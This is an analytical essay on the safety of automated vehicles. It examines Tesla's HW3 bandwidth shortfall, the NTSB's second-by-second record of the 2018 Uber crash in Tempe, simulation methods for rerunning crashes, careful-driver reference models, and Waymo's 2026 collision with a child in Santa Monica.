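A hardware fault can lower the whole curve without anyone outside the company being able to tell. Elon Musk described what may be a case of this at Tesla's annual shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026. The fullest account is *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. An owner asked about the memory bandwidth of Hardware 3 (HW3), the driving computer in about 4 million Teslas built from roughly 2019 to 2023. Musk replied that HW3's effective bandwidth was only about an eighth of its successor AI4's, instead of the intended third. He attributed this to what looked like a hardware bug in a component that another company had designed, inside the chip's network controller. He did not name the supplier or say when Tesla had found the problem.

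Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processors. A neural network has to read its stored values every time it processes an image, so low bandwidth slows it down even if the processors are fast. Tesla's published figures were 68 gigabytes a second for HW3 and 224 for AI4, which is consistent with the intended factor of three. An eighth of AI4's bandwidth would be 28 gigabytes a second, about 40% of the figure advertised for HW3. If a network had to read one gigabyte per image, this would take about 15 milliseconds at the advertised rate and 36 at the lower one. Engineers could accept that delay or shrink the network to avoid it, but a smaller network would usually miss more. Schock (2026), in *Tesla HW3*, reports that owners of HW3 cars will get a slimmed-down version of the current driving software.

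In April 2026, Musk had given investors the same one-eighth figure without mentioning a bug. He told them that HW3 "simply does not have the capability" for driving without supervision, Quartz (2026) reported. Anyone who heard only that statement would have concluded that HW3 was an old chip that had reached its limit. According to IT之家, Tesla had earlier attributed HW3's shortcomings to the task needing more computing than expected. The two explanations still overlapped in December, when Musk called the shortfall a fundamental limitation, according to Schock's article, which was written with AI assistance.

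Several outlets carried the December statement, so there is little doubt that Musk made it, but the claim that the chip has this fault still depends on his word. Admitting a defect in 4 million cars is against Tesla's interest, and WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) mentions the threat of lawsuits. However, blaming an unnamed supplier is easier than admitting that Tesla underestimated the job. An independent laboratory could settle the question by measuring the bandwidth of a computer taken from one of the cars.

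None of these reports links the bug to a crash, and the cars need a supervising driver, so their software is not an ADS in the full sense. The case still shows a weakness in the idea of a best available curve. Investigators who took the chip as they found it might conclude that Tesla's software was as good as the hardware allowed and that the remaining errors were inherent, when the same errors could come from an engineering fault if the chip was considered as Tesla had designed it. They would have to measure the hardware against its specification before judging the software.

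### From the simulator to a production car

Simulator experiments can show that delay worsens driving in the system tested, because researchers control the delay and can repeat the same routes. But they can't establish which latencies are safe or unsafe for cars in general. The commercial vehicle that Liu and colleagues cite drives on real roads with an average latency of 164 milliseconds, which is longer than the delay at which driving got sharply worse in the CARLA study. A victim's lawyer therefore can't treat 150 milliseconds as a legal limit, nor can a maker claim its car is safe just because its latency stays under 100 milliseconds.

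In some ways, the simulated driving was also easier than real driving. The delay was constant within each test, whereas a real computer's delay varies, and the multi-resolution study lists the effect of that variation as an open question. The delays that researchers add to the software leave out the time real brakes take to build up pressure. In other ways the simulated driving was harder, mainly because of the frozen commands. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so the results can't be corrected by a simple factor.

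To let others check its curve, a maker would have to run the same kind of experiment on the software version and computer in its cars. It would have to publish collisions, near misses and needless stops at each of several added delays, separately for the speeds and weather conditions in its operational design domain. It would also have to explain what the car does while it waits, since that could change the result more than the delay itself. Finally, it would have to publish how latency from sensor to brake varies in normal driving, including the rare long delays.

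Those figures would show how sensitive the car is to delay, but not whether the maker chose a good setting. Judging that choice would require the same tests on the settings the maker rejected, with far more than 12 runs of each. Distinguishing a 1% collision rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 runs at each setting by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference).

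A maker is unlikely to publish all of this voluntarily, because competitors would learn a good deal about its software. It could instead run the tests for a regulator or an independent laboratory, which should choose the scenarios and delays so that the maker can't leave out the ones where its car does badly.

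## Onboard records: the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driven by Uber's experimental ADS hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Fortune (2019) gave her name as Elaine Herzberg. Simulator tests can show how much delay a driving system tolerates, but to explain one death, investigators need a record of what the software was computing at the time, which they had in this case.

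The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the crash. Most of what outsiders know comes from its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's self-driving division gave investigators the car's data and a playback of its sensor readings. Volvo's control modules also recorded the car's movements around the impact, and those records matched Uber's. But investigators had only Uber's data for the software's labels and predictions. The NTSB's companion *Vehicle Automation Report* lists Uber's chief of staff for self-driving as a member of the group that examined the software.

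### From detection to impact

Street lights lit the dry road. The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the speed limit, and Herzberg was walking across the road from its left.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No predicted path; she is about 107 m ahead |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
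| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software recognises an emergency but withholds braking |
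| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0 | | Impact at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The car slowed by about 6 mph in the last 2.5 seconds, but only because its route turned right at the next junction. KQED's *Safety Agency* reports that the software recognised the emergency about 1.3 seconds before impact, but the NTSB's final report changed this figure to 1.2.

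### Why the software predicted the wrong path

Uber's software labelled an object, then gave it a typical goal for that label. It used the goal and the object's earlier positions to generate possible paths. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to keep moving along the lane, and a bicycle could get the same goal. The software gave no goal to an object labelled "other", treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

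Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and started tracking it as a new object. It needed at least two positions to calculate a speed, so after most label changes it briefly treated Herzberg as stationary. She was walking at about 1.7 m/s, judging by the width of the lanes.

Discarding her earlier positions does not explain every wrong prediction, though. The NTSB's table lists only changes, so the "bicycle" label apparently lasted from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. In that time she moved nearly 2 metres towards the car's lane. The software had her recent positions but kept predicting that she would travel along the lane to the left. It seems to have given more weight to the goal that came with the label than to her actual movement. Keeping the old positions would have helped only if the software had also given them enough weight.

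The software also had no goal for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Fortune and others correctly reported this as a failure to consider jaywalkers, but they left out the role of its unstable labels. The software might have predicted that Herzberg would cross if it had either a crossing goal or a stable pedestrian label, which would have let it project her path from her speed.

Uber should have expected people to cross there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but it had not included jaywalking in the software's list of goals.

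The software made its last wrong prediction 1.5 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. It again treated her as stationary and planned to pass on her right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan no longer worked.

### Why the car did not brake

When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg, judging by its logged speeds. To stop in that distance, it had to brake at about 0.85 g (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s²). Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, but Uber limited automatic braking to 0.71 g, or 7 m/s².

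Uber also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s² per second. At that rate, a car that isn't already slowing takes 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g, longer than the time left before the impact.

If a hazard called for harder or more sudden braking than these limits allowed, the software treated it as an emergency. It then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently.

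Uber's emergency plan relied on the operator to step in within one second, but the software did not alert the operator when that second began. An alert would probably not have saved Herzberg, because the operator looked up from a phone about a second before impact anyway. Still, a system that relies on a person to act within one second should alert that person when the second starts.

After the suppression, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an impact.

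The table gives rough estimates of how fast the car would have hit Herzberg if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before the original impact, assuming she was still in its path.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Within both of Uber's limits | About 31 mph |
| Up to 0.71 g, building up four times as fast | About 22 mph |
| Full 0.92 g immediately | Stops a metre or two short |

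Real brakes need a moment to build up pressure, so even with full braking the car would probably have hit her at low speed. Removing the suppression alone would only have started the gradual slowdown a second earlier, because the software would still have calculated that it couldn't prevent the collision within its limits. To cut the impact speed to 22 mph, Uber would have had to remove the suppression, allow braking to soften a crash and let the braking force build up faster. An impact at 22 mph has about a third of the energy of one at 39 mph.

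### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's ADS was on. Volvo and Uber both considered these features incompatible with the ADS. The radars in the two companies' systems used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake controller had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

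Volvo simulated how its system would have handled 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In most of the 17, the car did not need to stop, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an obvious interest in a good result. The outcome also looks a little better than the system's ratings. According to the NTSB, the system could handle pedestrians at speeds of up to 43 mph and cut the car's speed by up to 28 mph. In the simulation, the car slowed from about 44 mph to under 10, a drop of about 34 mph or more.

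Physical tests partly supported this. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In tests by the European safety programme Euro NCAP, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided an adult dummy crossing the road at car speeds of up to 37 mph.

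In the simulation, Volvo's system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. Their responses differed much more. Both systems gave the driver a chance to act first, but Volvo's sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and then braked automatically. Uber's left braking to the operator, without a warning, during the last second in which it could have helped.

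The simulation makes it hard to argue that a car of that period had too little time to respond to Herzberg. The car that hit her already carried equipment that probably could have prevented the collision, or at least could have greatly reduced the impact speed. This does not show that Volvo's system was a better ADS, since it only had to watch for imminent collisions and could leave the rest of the driving to a person.

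### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with different software. The new version keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and allows for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It no longer suppresses braking, it brakes to make a crash less severe, and its braking can build up four times as fast. Uber also changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on which system takes priority, so Volvo's emergency braking now stays on.

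Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. In the simulation, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, which prevented the crash.

This is good evidence that the old software performed well below what the car's sensors allowed. It isn't conclusive, because Uber ran the simulation itself and its engineers already knew which crash they needed to prevent. It also doesn't show that engineers could have written the newer software six months earlier, although keeping a list of positions the software had already calculated did not require a new scientific method.

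Removing the suppression could have made the car brake for more false alarms. Uber told the NTSB that it had seen no increase, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, down from a maximum of 45 mph before the crash. At 25 mph, a car that recognised a hazard only 1.2 seconds ahead could still stop about 2.5 metres short of it under the new braking rules. Lowering the speed may therefore have improved safety as much as some of the software changes did.

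### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows the operator looking down for about a third of the time it was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The last glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked after the impact.

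Cooper and Levy doubt that the operator could have helped, because a government study found that drivers need 17 seconds on average to regain full control of an automated car. That seems the wrong comparison, because Uber required its operators to be ready at all times, watching the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake pedal.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. Its cautious estimate of the latest moment for full braking was about two seconds before impact, when the car was about 38 metres away and could have stopped in about 21 metres.

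The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails, as contributing causes. It traced all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed, as did Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which the NTSB thought drugs might have influenced.

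Uber had a good deal of evidence that operators might not be watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, although it rarely reviewed the videos, usually only after someone reported a problem. About five months before the crash, it stopped putting a second person in each car. That person mostly took notes but could also have noticed a hazard or an operator watching television.

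The self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management. After the crash, Uber set up a safety department and put two people back in each car. It also installed cameras that sound a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

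The NTSB accepted that experimental software will make mistakes, including misidentifying objects, but it criticised Uber for failing to protect the public from errors it should have expected. That reasoning would apply even if part of the software's failure had come from an inherent limit. A maker that knows its car will sometimes misidentify people has a reason to keep the emergency braking on and make sure someone is watching.

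Only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced criminal charges. In March 2019, prosecutors from neighbouring Yavapai County announced that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, so no court decided whether the software's design was negligent. The NTSB's findings cannot substitute for a ruling, because the agency does not assign legal fault and US law bars its accident reports from evidence in civil suits for damages.

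### Did the sensors disagree for six seconds?

Cooper and Levy use the Tempe crash as their main example of a badly handled accuracy–speed trade-off. In their account, the sensors gave conflicting information about whether a pedestrian was in front of the car, and the car failed to resolve the conflict for "over six seconds". By the time the sensor readings agreed, the car had already hit her.

The log does not support this account. The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so no conflict about her could have lasted more than six seconds. The six-second figure may come from the NTSB's preliminary report of May 2018, which put the first detection at about six seconds before impact. The software also never classified her as a pedestrian, so there was no point at which the sensors agreed that she was one.

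After the first radar reading, every label in the NTSB's table came from the lidar. The software was therefore changing its earlier interpretation of the lidar data, not waiting for two sensors to agree. It kept detecting the pedestrian until the impact and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

Cooper and Levy could reply that the published table is only a selection, and that the software combined lidar, radar and camera data when it chose a label. In the forward camera's recording, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. The lidar must therefore have detected her well before the camera had a usable image, which may have contributed to the changing labels. Nobody outside the investigation can rule this out without the full data. But it wouldn't explain why the software predicted the wrong path while the label stayed "bicycle".

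The software was making decisions throughout, although Cooper and colleagues wrote in their earlier paper that it was unclear why the car could not make a decision. At almost every step, the software had a definite prediction, either that the pedestrian was standing still or that she was moving along the next lane, and each time it kept the car going.

The log also suggests that engineers would need to fix the rules for predicting movement and for braking. A measure of sensor disagreement might have missed problems with these rules. If the sensors had disagreed for six seconds, the remedy would instead be a better way to settle conflicts between them.

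Cooper and Levy make a stronger argument when they say the car should have slowed down while its classification was uncertain. If it had started braking gently, at 2 m/s², 3.9 seconds before the actual impact, it would have reached Herzberg's position about a second later than it did, at roughly 23 mph. She would have walked another 1.7 metres by then, perhaps enough to get clear. Several changes of label within a second or so were a good reason to slow down, but the software had no rule that made the car do so.

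### Where the 5.6 seconds went

The log makes it possible to divide the time between first detection and impact by the main reason the car did not respond.

| Seconds before impact | Duration | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 to 5.2 | 0.4 s | Only the radar had detected her, at long range |
| 5.2 to 4.2 | 1.0 s | Software treated an unknown object as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.5 | 1.7 s | Software discarded her earlier positions at each change of label |
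| 2.5 to 1.5 | 1.0 s | Software expected a bicycle to follow its lane |
| 1.5 to 1.2 | 0.3 s | Software again treated her as stationary and tried to steer round her |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | 1.0 s | Software withheld braking in case of a false alarm |
| 0.2 to 0 | 0.2 s | Software would not brake hard for a crash it could not prevent |

The accuracy–speed trade-off could plausibly explain the first 0.4 seconds. Herzberg was about 107 metres away, the lidar's stated range was "over 100 meters", and one radar reading is a weak reason to brake. We could generously add the next second, for a total of 1.4 seconds at most, because an object at that distance returns few laser points and the software may have needed time to identify it.

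The crash was still avoidable after those 1.4 seconds. The car was about 80 metres from Herzberg and could have stopped by braking at 2.5 m/s², roughly a third of Uber's limit. Even with a correct prediction only 2.5 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped by braking at about 4 m/s², which the software could also have applied without triggering the suppression.

Poor path prediction accounts for the next 3 seconds. The software only had to detect that something was moving towards the car's lane, and for that it needed Herzberg's successive positions. It did not have to identify her. Uber might have argued that identifying a person with a bicycle at night is hard for any ADS, and the NTSB agreed that identifying objects is difficult. If the lidar turned ten times a second, as many do, it scanned her about 30 times in those 3 seconds. More time under the same rules would not have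 helped much, because the software kept discarding the positions or giving them too little weight.

Uber may have had a reason for discarding the old positions. A change of label can mean that the software has mixed up two objects, and the old positions would then produce a false speed. The NTSB's report gives no such explanation from Uber, and the later software kept the positions. On this evidence, most of the 3 seconds looks like an engineering fault, since the fix gave the car better information without making it wait longer. The missing crossing goal also looks like an engineering fault, since Uber could have corrected it.

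The one-second suppression of emergency braking was a trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards. It delayed the car's response, and Uber had chosen to apply the same wait to every emergency, whatever the sensors had found. In the last 0.2 seconds, the car did not brake fully because Uber had ruled out hard braking just to soften a crash. By then, full braking could have cut the impact speed by only about 4 mph.

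The NTSB thought a brief suppression might be reasonable in experimental software, but objected to combining it with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable. Its report gives no figures for how often the suppression prevented needless hard braking at 45 mph, or how many real emergencies it made worse.

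## Reconstructions: comparing the car with a careful human driver

The Tempe log records what Uber's software did, but not what the car would have done with a fault repaired or at a lower speed. To find that out, investigators have to rebuild the crash in a simulator and rerun it with one thing changed. Uber reran the Tempe crash with its newer software, and Volvo reran it with its own emergency braking. Investigators can also replace the car's software with a reference driver, a model of a careful human, to see whether a person would have done better.

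### Rebuilding the scene

An ADS usually records its own position and the position, size and heading of each object it detects. Software converts these records into map coordinates, so that simulated cars and pedestrians move as the real ones did. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) keeps the other vehicle on a preset path while the automated car makes its own decisions. It grades the outcome by how many seconds the two were from colliding, and counts anything up to half a second as a near-crash. This is more useful than recording only whether they collided, because a rerun that avoids the crash by a tenth of a second is weak evidence that the investigators' change would have prevented it.

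Before investigators change anything, the rerun should reproduce the crash at about the recorded place and speed. If it doesn't, the reconstruction is missing something.

Replaying other vehicles' recorded paths becomes unreliable once the tested car behaves differently than it did on the road. If it brakes earlier, the simulated vehicle behind it still follows its recorded path and can drive into it. *AETHER* (2026) compared 656 pairs of runs, one with recorded traffic and one with traffic that could react. Reactive traffic reduced collisions that were not the tested car's fault by 28 per 100 runs, while the change in at-fault collisions was small enough to be chance. With recorded traffic, 98% of the not-at-fault collisions between vehicles were rear-end collisions, and the tested car had braked hard beforehand in only 6%. If a manufacturer uses a simple replay to argue that earlier braking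 would have caused a rear-end crash, the crash may therefore result from a flaw in the simulation.

Pedestrians also react, and nobody knows exactly how a particular person would have moved if the car had slowed. Volvo dealt with this by varying Herzberg's speed and angle. A newer idea is to have a video model generate what the car's front camera would have recorded if the car had braked earlier. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) mentions liability assessment as a use, and stresses that the answer must concern the actual episode rather than a plausible alternative. This is demanding because a generated pedestrian who walks slightly faster than the real one could turn a collision into a near miss.

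### Three reruns

To test a claim that lack of time caused a crash, investigators need at least three simulation reruns. In one, they reduce latency to nearly zero by pausing the simulation while the software computes. In another, they keep the recorded latency and repair the suspected fault. In the third, they leave the software unchanged and have the car approach more slowly.

| Latency near zero | Fault repaired | Slower approach | Likely explanation |
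|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | Crash | Crash | Too little time; possibly an inherent limit, if none of the delay was waste |
| Crash | No crash | Crash | Engineering fault; the accuracy–speed trade-off does not explain the crash |
| No crash | No crash | Either | The fault and the delay both contributed |
| Either | Crash | No crash | The car's speed left it too little room, so the maker has to justify the speed |
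| Crash | Crash | Crash | No remedy was available, or investigators suspected the wrong fault |

Pausing the simulation removes the delay from computing, but not the time the car spends collecting extra frames to confirm an object. Investigators would have to vary that time separately. They should also test the slower, more accurate detector that the engineers rejected, again with the simulation paused. If the chosen detector misses the pedestrian and the slower one detects her, the need for a fast detector may explain the miss. If both miss her, more computing time would not have helped.

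To test a slower approach, a reconstruction has to keep the car's distance from the pedestrian when she first becomes visible the same as in the actual crash. Otherwise the car arrives after she has crossed, and almost any change to the trip would seem to prevent the crash, including a longer wait at the previous red light.

### Searching for a bad setting

These reruns only work if someone already suspects a fault. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for one. The program first finds the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the crash. In one example, the open-source driving system LAV stopped suddenly in a roundabout behind a red truck, and removing the truck prevented the stop. The program then compares the messages between software modules in the two runs to find which module diverged first. Finally, it restores the truck and changes that module's settings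 until the car no longer stops. LAV had calculated a probability of about 0.2 that it should brake, which was above its braking threshold of 0.1. With a higher threshold, the car drove through.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 144 simulated collisions and sudden stops of 12 types, using two driving systems, LAV and Baidu's Apollo. For 10 of the types, it identified a setting responsible for the failure. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and limiting the search to the module that diverged first reduced the number to try by 85.8% on average. Without that step, the search found nothing in 12 hours.

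In one case, Apollo hit a slow-moving car because it treated the car as stationary. The car was moving at 0.98 m/s, just below Apollo's 0.99 m/s threshold for a stationary object. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 m/s prevented the collision. A faster computer would still have used the wrong threshold, so the trade-off between accuracy and speed would be a poor explanation for that crash.

The method failed on two types of crash in which the software lacked a feature, such as a way to avoid being hit from the side. It would probably fail on the Uber crash too, because Uber's software had no goal for people crossing the road, so there was no setting to correct. The method also needs software with separate modules. If a single neural network does the driving, the program can identify the truck but not what went wrong inside the network.

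A setting that prevents one crash can also cause others. When LAV stopped for the wrong traffic light, the program raised the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 to correct the error, which could make the car ignore real red lights. Feng and colleagues checked their changes on 200 slightly altered versions of the original scenes and found that the car completed more of its trips than before. But variations on scenes where the car braked wrongly are a poor test of how often it would fail to brake when it should.

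Feng and colleagues also required the search to leave the car's approach to the scene unchanged, because the program could otherwise prevent every crash by keeping the car parked. This rule makes sense for finding bad settings, but an investigator who used only this method would never find that a car had been going too fast before the hazard appeared.

Other methods help engineers choose what to repair. *MoDitector* (2025) counts a planning error only if the planned path hits an object that earlier modules reported, so hitting a pedestrian whom the detector missed isn't treated as a planning error. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a way to rank possible causes from the recording alone. This is useful when nobody can rerun a crash, but a highly ranked cause still has to be tested.

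### How to model a careful driver

A maker may admit that its car performed imperfectly but argue that a human driver would have done no better. To check this, investigators need to specify what kind of driver they mean and how quickly that driver reacts.

Waymo has published a reference driver model called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that its response times come from human drivers who were watching the road when a conflict arose. Response time rises in a straight line with ramp-up time, which is roughly how long a situation takes to turn from normal into an obvious conflict. A child who darts into the road produces a short ramp-up and a fast response, while a car that drifts slowly out of its lane produces a longer ramp-up and a slower response. Waymo can raise or lower the whole line,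 which is like choosing a slower or quicker percentile of human drivers. Once the model responds, it brakes with steadily increasing force up to a maximum, and it can also swerve, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023).

NIEON is a demanding standard in one respect, because its model driver is never drunk or looking at a phone, as real drivers sometimes are. However, Waymo designed the test for situations in which its car only has to respond to someone else's action, so the test doesn't cover whether a better driver would have approached differently. Waymo combines it with other tests and does not treat it as a complete measure of safety.

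British and UN rules use a broader standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 measures safety against "careful and competent" human drivers, and the UN's rules for automated lane keeping use nearly the same words. In the 2023 survey of driver models, being careful includes perceiving risk in time. A driver who meets that standard may slow down before anyone steps into the road, but the standard doesn't define by how much. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that simulated tests concentrate on avoiding collisions, and they propose a framework for judging driving as a whole.

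Much of the research on reference drivers comes from the companies that the models are used to help judge. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), which presents another model of how people avoid crashes, had four authors who worked for Waymo, and Waymo paid Delft University of Technology for part of the research. Company involvement doesn't make the models wrong, and publishing them lets others criticise them. But even outsiders who have read the method can't check how a company applied it to a particular crash without the inputs.

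### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road, passing between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, and hit her about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone.

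In the notice that opened its own investigation, NHTSA (2026) wrote that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, reported that the Suburban was in a queue at a stop sign. In both accounts, the car was passing stopped vehicles that could hide a child.

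Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. It adds that, in Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The post doesn't name the model, which is presumably NIEON.

The comparison is plausible. If the car and the human both brake at 7 m/s², the human would hit her at 14 mph instead of 6 by starting to brake about 0.3 seconds later than the car, which is a reasonable gap between a computer and an alert person. But Waymo's post doesn't give the human's response time, and the result is sensitive to it. If the human responded a tenth of a second sooner, the impact speed would be 12 mph.

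Approach speed matters at least as much. The car was moving at 6 mph when it reached her and needed only about another half a metre to stop. With the same latency and braking, it would have stopped before reaching her from any speed below about 16 mph. Braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here 17² − 6², or 253, which is the square of 15.9. A slower car also travels less far before it starts to brake, which adds to the margin.

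The table extends this to other cases, using assumed response times of 0.2 seconds for the car and 0.5 seconds for the human. The car's assumed response time places the girl about 5.1 metres ahead when she first became visible. Waymo has published neither response time for this crash, so the results are only illustrative.

| Approach speed | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 0.2 s (car) | Hits at 6 mph, as happened |
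| 17 mph | 0.5 s (human) | Hits at 14 mph, as in Waymo's comparison |
| 17 mph | Near zero | Stops about 1 m short |
| 15 mph | 0.2 s (car) | Stops about 0.6 m short |
| 15 mph | 0.5 s (human) | Hits at 10 mph |
| 12 mph | 0.5 s (human) | Stops about 0.4 m short |
| 25 mph | 0.5 s (human) | Hits at 25 mph, before braking starts |

This was one of the rare crashes in which a tenth of a second could have decided whether the car hit anyone. Waymo could truthfully say that its car ran out of time, although its post doesn't make that argument. The car would also have avoided the collision if it had been going 2 mph slower. An attentive human approaching at 12 mph would have avoided it too, despite responding later than the car, but a human driving at the speed limit would have hit her much harder than the Waymo did.

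Waymo's comparison seems to assume the human driver would also have been going 17 mph. It therefore tests whether the car responded faster than a person would, but not whether a careful person would have been going that fast. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, makes this objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* to companies that describe crashes as physically unavoidable. Waymo's post doesn't use the word "unavoidable", but its comparison has the same gap. Koopman also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old drivers but much worse safety records.

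The posted limits support both sides. The car's 17 mph was 8 mph below the limit for the place where it hit the girl, and the authorities had evidently judged 25 mph acceptable there. But a few metres earlier the limit was 15 mph, and the school traffic and the row of stopped vehicles continued past the sign. The published figures don't show that the car broke the lower limit, because it could have accelerated gently from 15 to 17 mph after the sign. But if it did obey that limit, it was accelerating beside a queue of cars outside a school.

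Driving 50 metres at 12 mph instead of 17 would have added only a little time, less than three seconds. The delays would add up if the car did this beside every row of parked vehicles, but school drop-off happens at known times, and a maker can mark schools on its map. Waymo already presents this kind of caution as part of its design. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes its car as yielding to incautious road users even when it has the right of way.

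As with a trade-off setting, hindsight can make 17 mph look careless, so investigators would need to compare several speeds over many recorded drop-offs. They could also measure how fast drivers with good safety records pass the same queue. Based on the published facts, I think 17 mph was probably too fast for a careful driver beside that queue, though nobody has published measurements that would settle the question.

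NHTSA's investigation, which opened on 28 January 2026, does cover the car's approach. The agency is examining whether the car used "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, and what the car did after the impact. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, and NHTSA does not appear to have closed or upgraded it by early December. In its preliminary report, released on 3 March 2026, the NTSB listed all aspects of the crash as under investigation and had not yet determined a probable cause.

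### Who can rerun the crash

Waymo could run most of these tests itself, because it has the recordings, the software and years of practice. Its 2020 report gave results from simulations of real events, including one in which the simulated car braked from 44 to 31 mph for a lorry that had failed to stop at a stop sign.

NHTSA asked Waymo for video from the 30 seconds before the impact, the paths the car was planning, and every simulation related to the crash. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes NHTSA's questions but not Waymo's answers. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

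Without the logs, outsiders have much less to work from. In *TRACE*, Salsabil and Elbaum (2026) rebuilt 52 crashes in a simulator from NHTSA crash reports and public maps, using language models to infer each vehicle's starting position and motion. This produces realistic scenes for testing other cars, but it is a weak basis for explaining a particular crash. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of Waymo's report to the regulator on the Santa Monica crash, gives only one speed, 6 mph, so anyone rebuilding the crash from that report alone would have to guess how fast the car had approached.

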